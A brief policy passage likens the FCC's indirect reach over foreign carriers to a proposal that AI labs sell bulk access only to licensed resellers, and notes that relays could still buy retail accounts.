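The FCC's rules directly bind only American carriers. Foreign companies file with the FCC because American carriers would otherwise refuse their calls that use US numbers, and the FCC has argued that it has the power to influence foreign companies indirectly in this way. Similarly, requiring Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to sell in bulk only to licensed resellers could lead an aggregator in Singapore to get a license if it wanted a contract and a discount. A relay in Shenzhen doesn't need a contract or a discount, because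 it can keep buying retail accounts through merchants.
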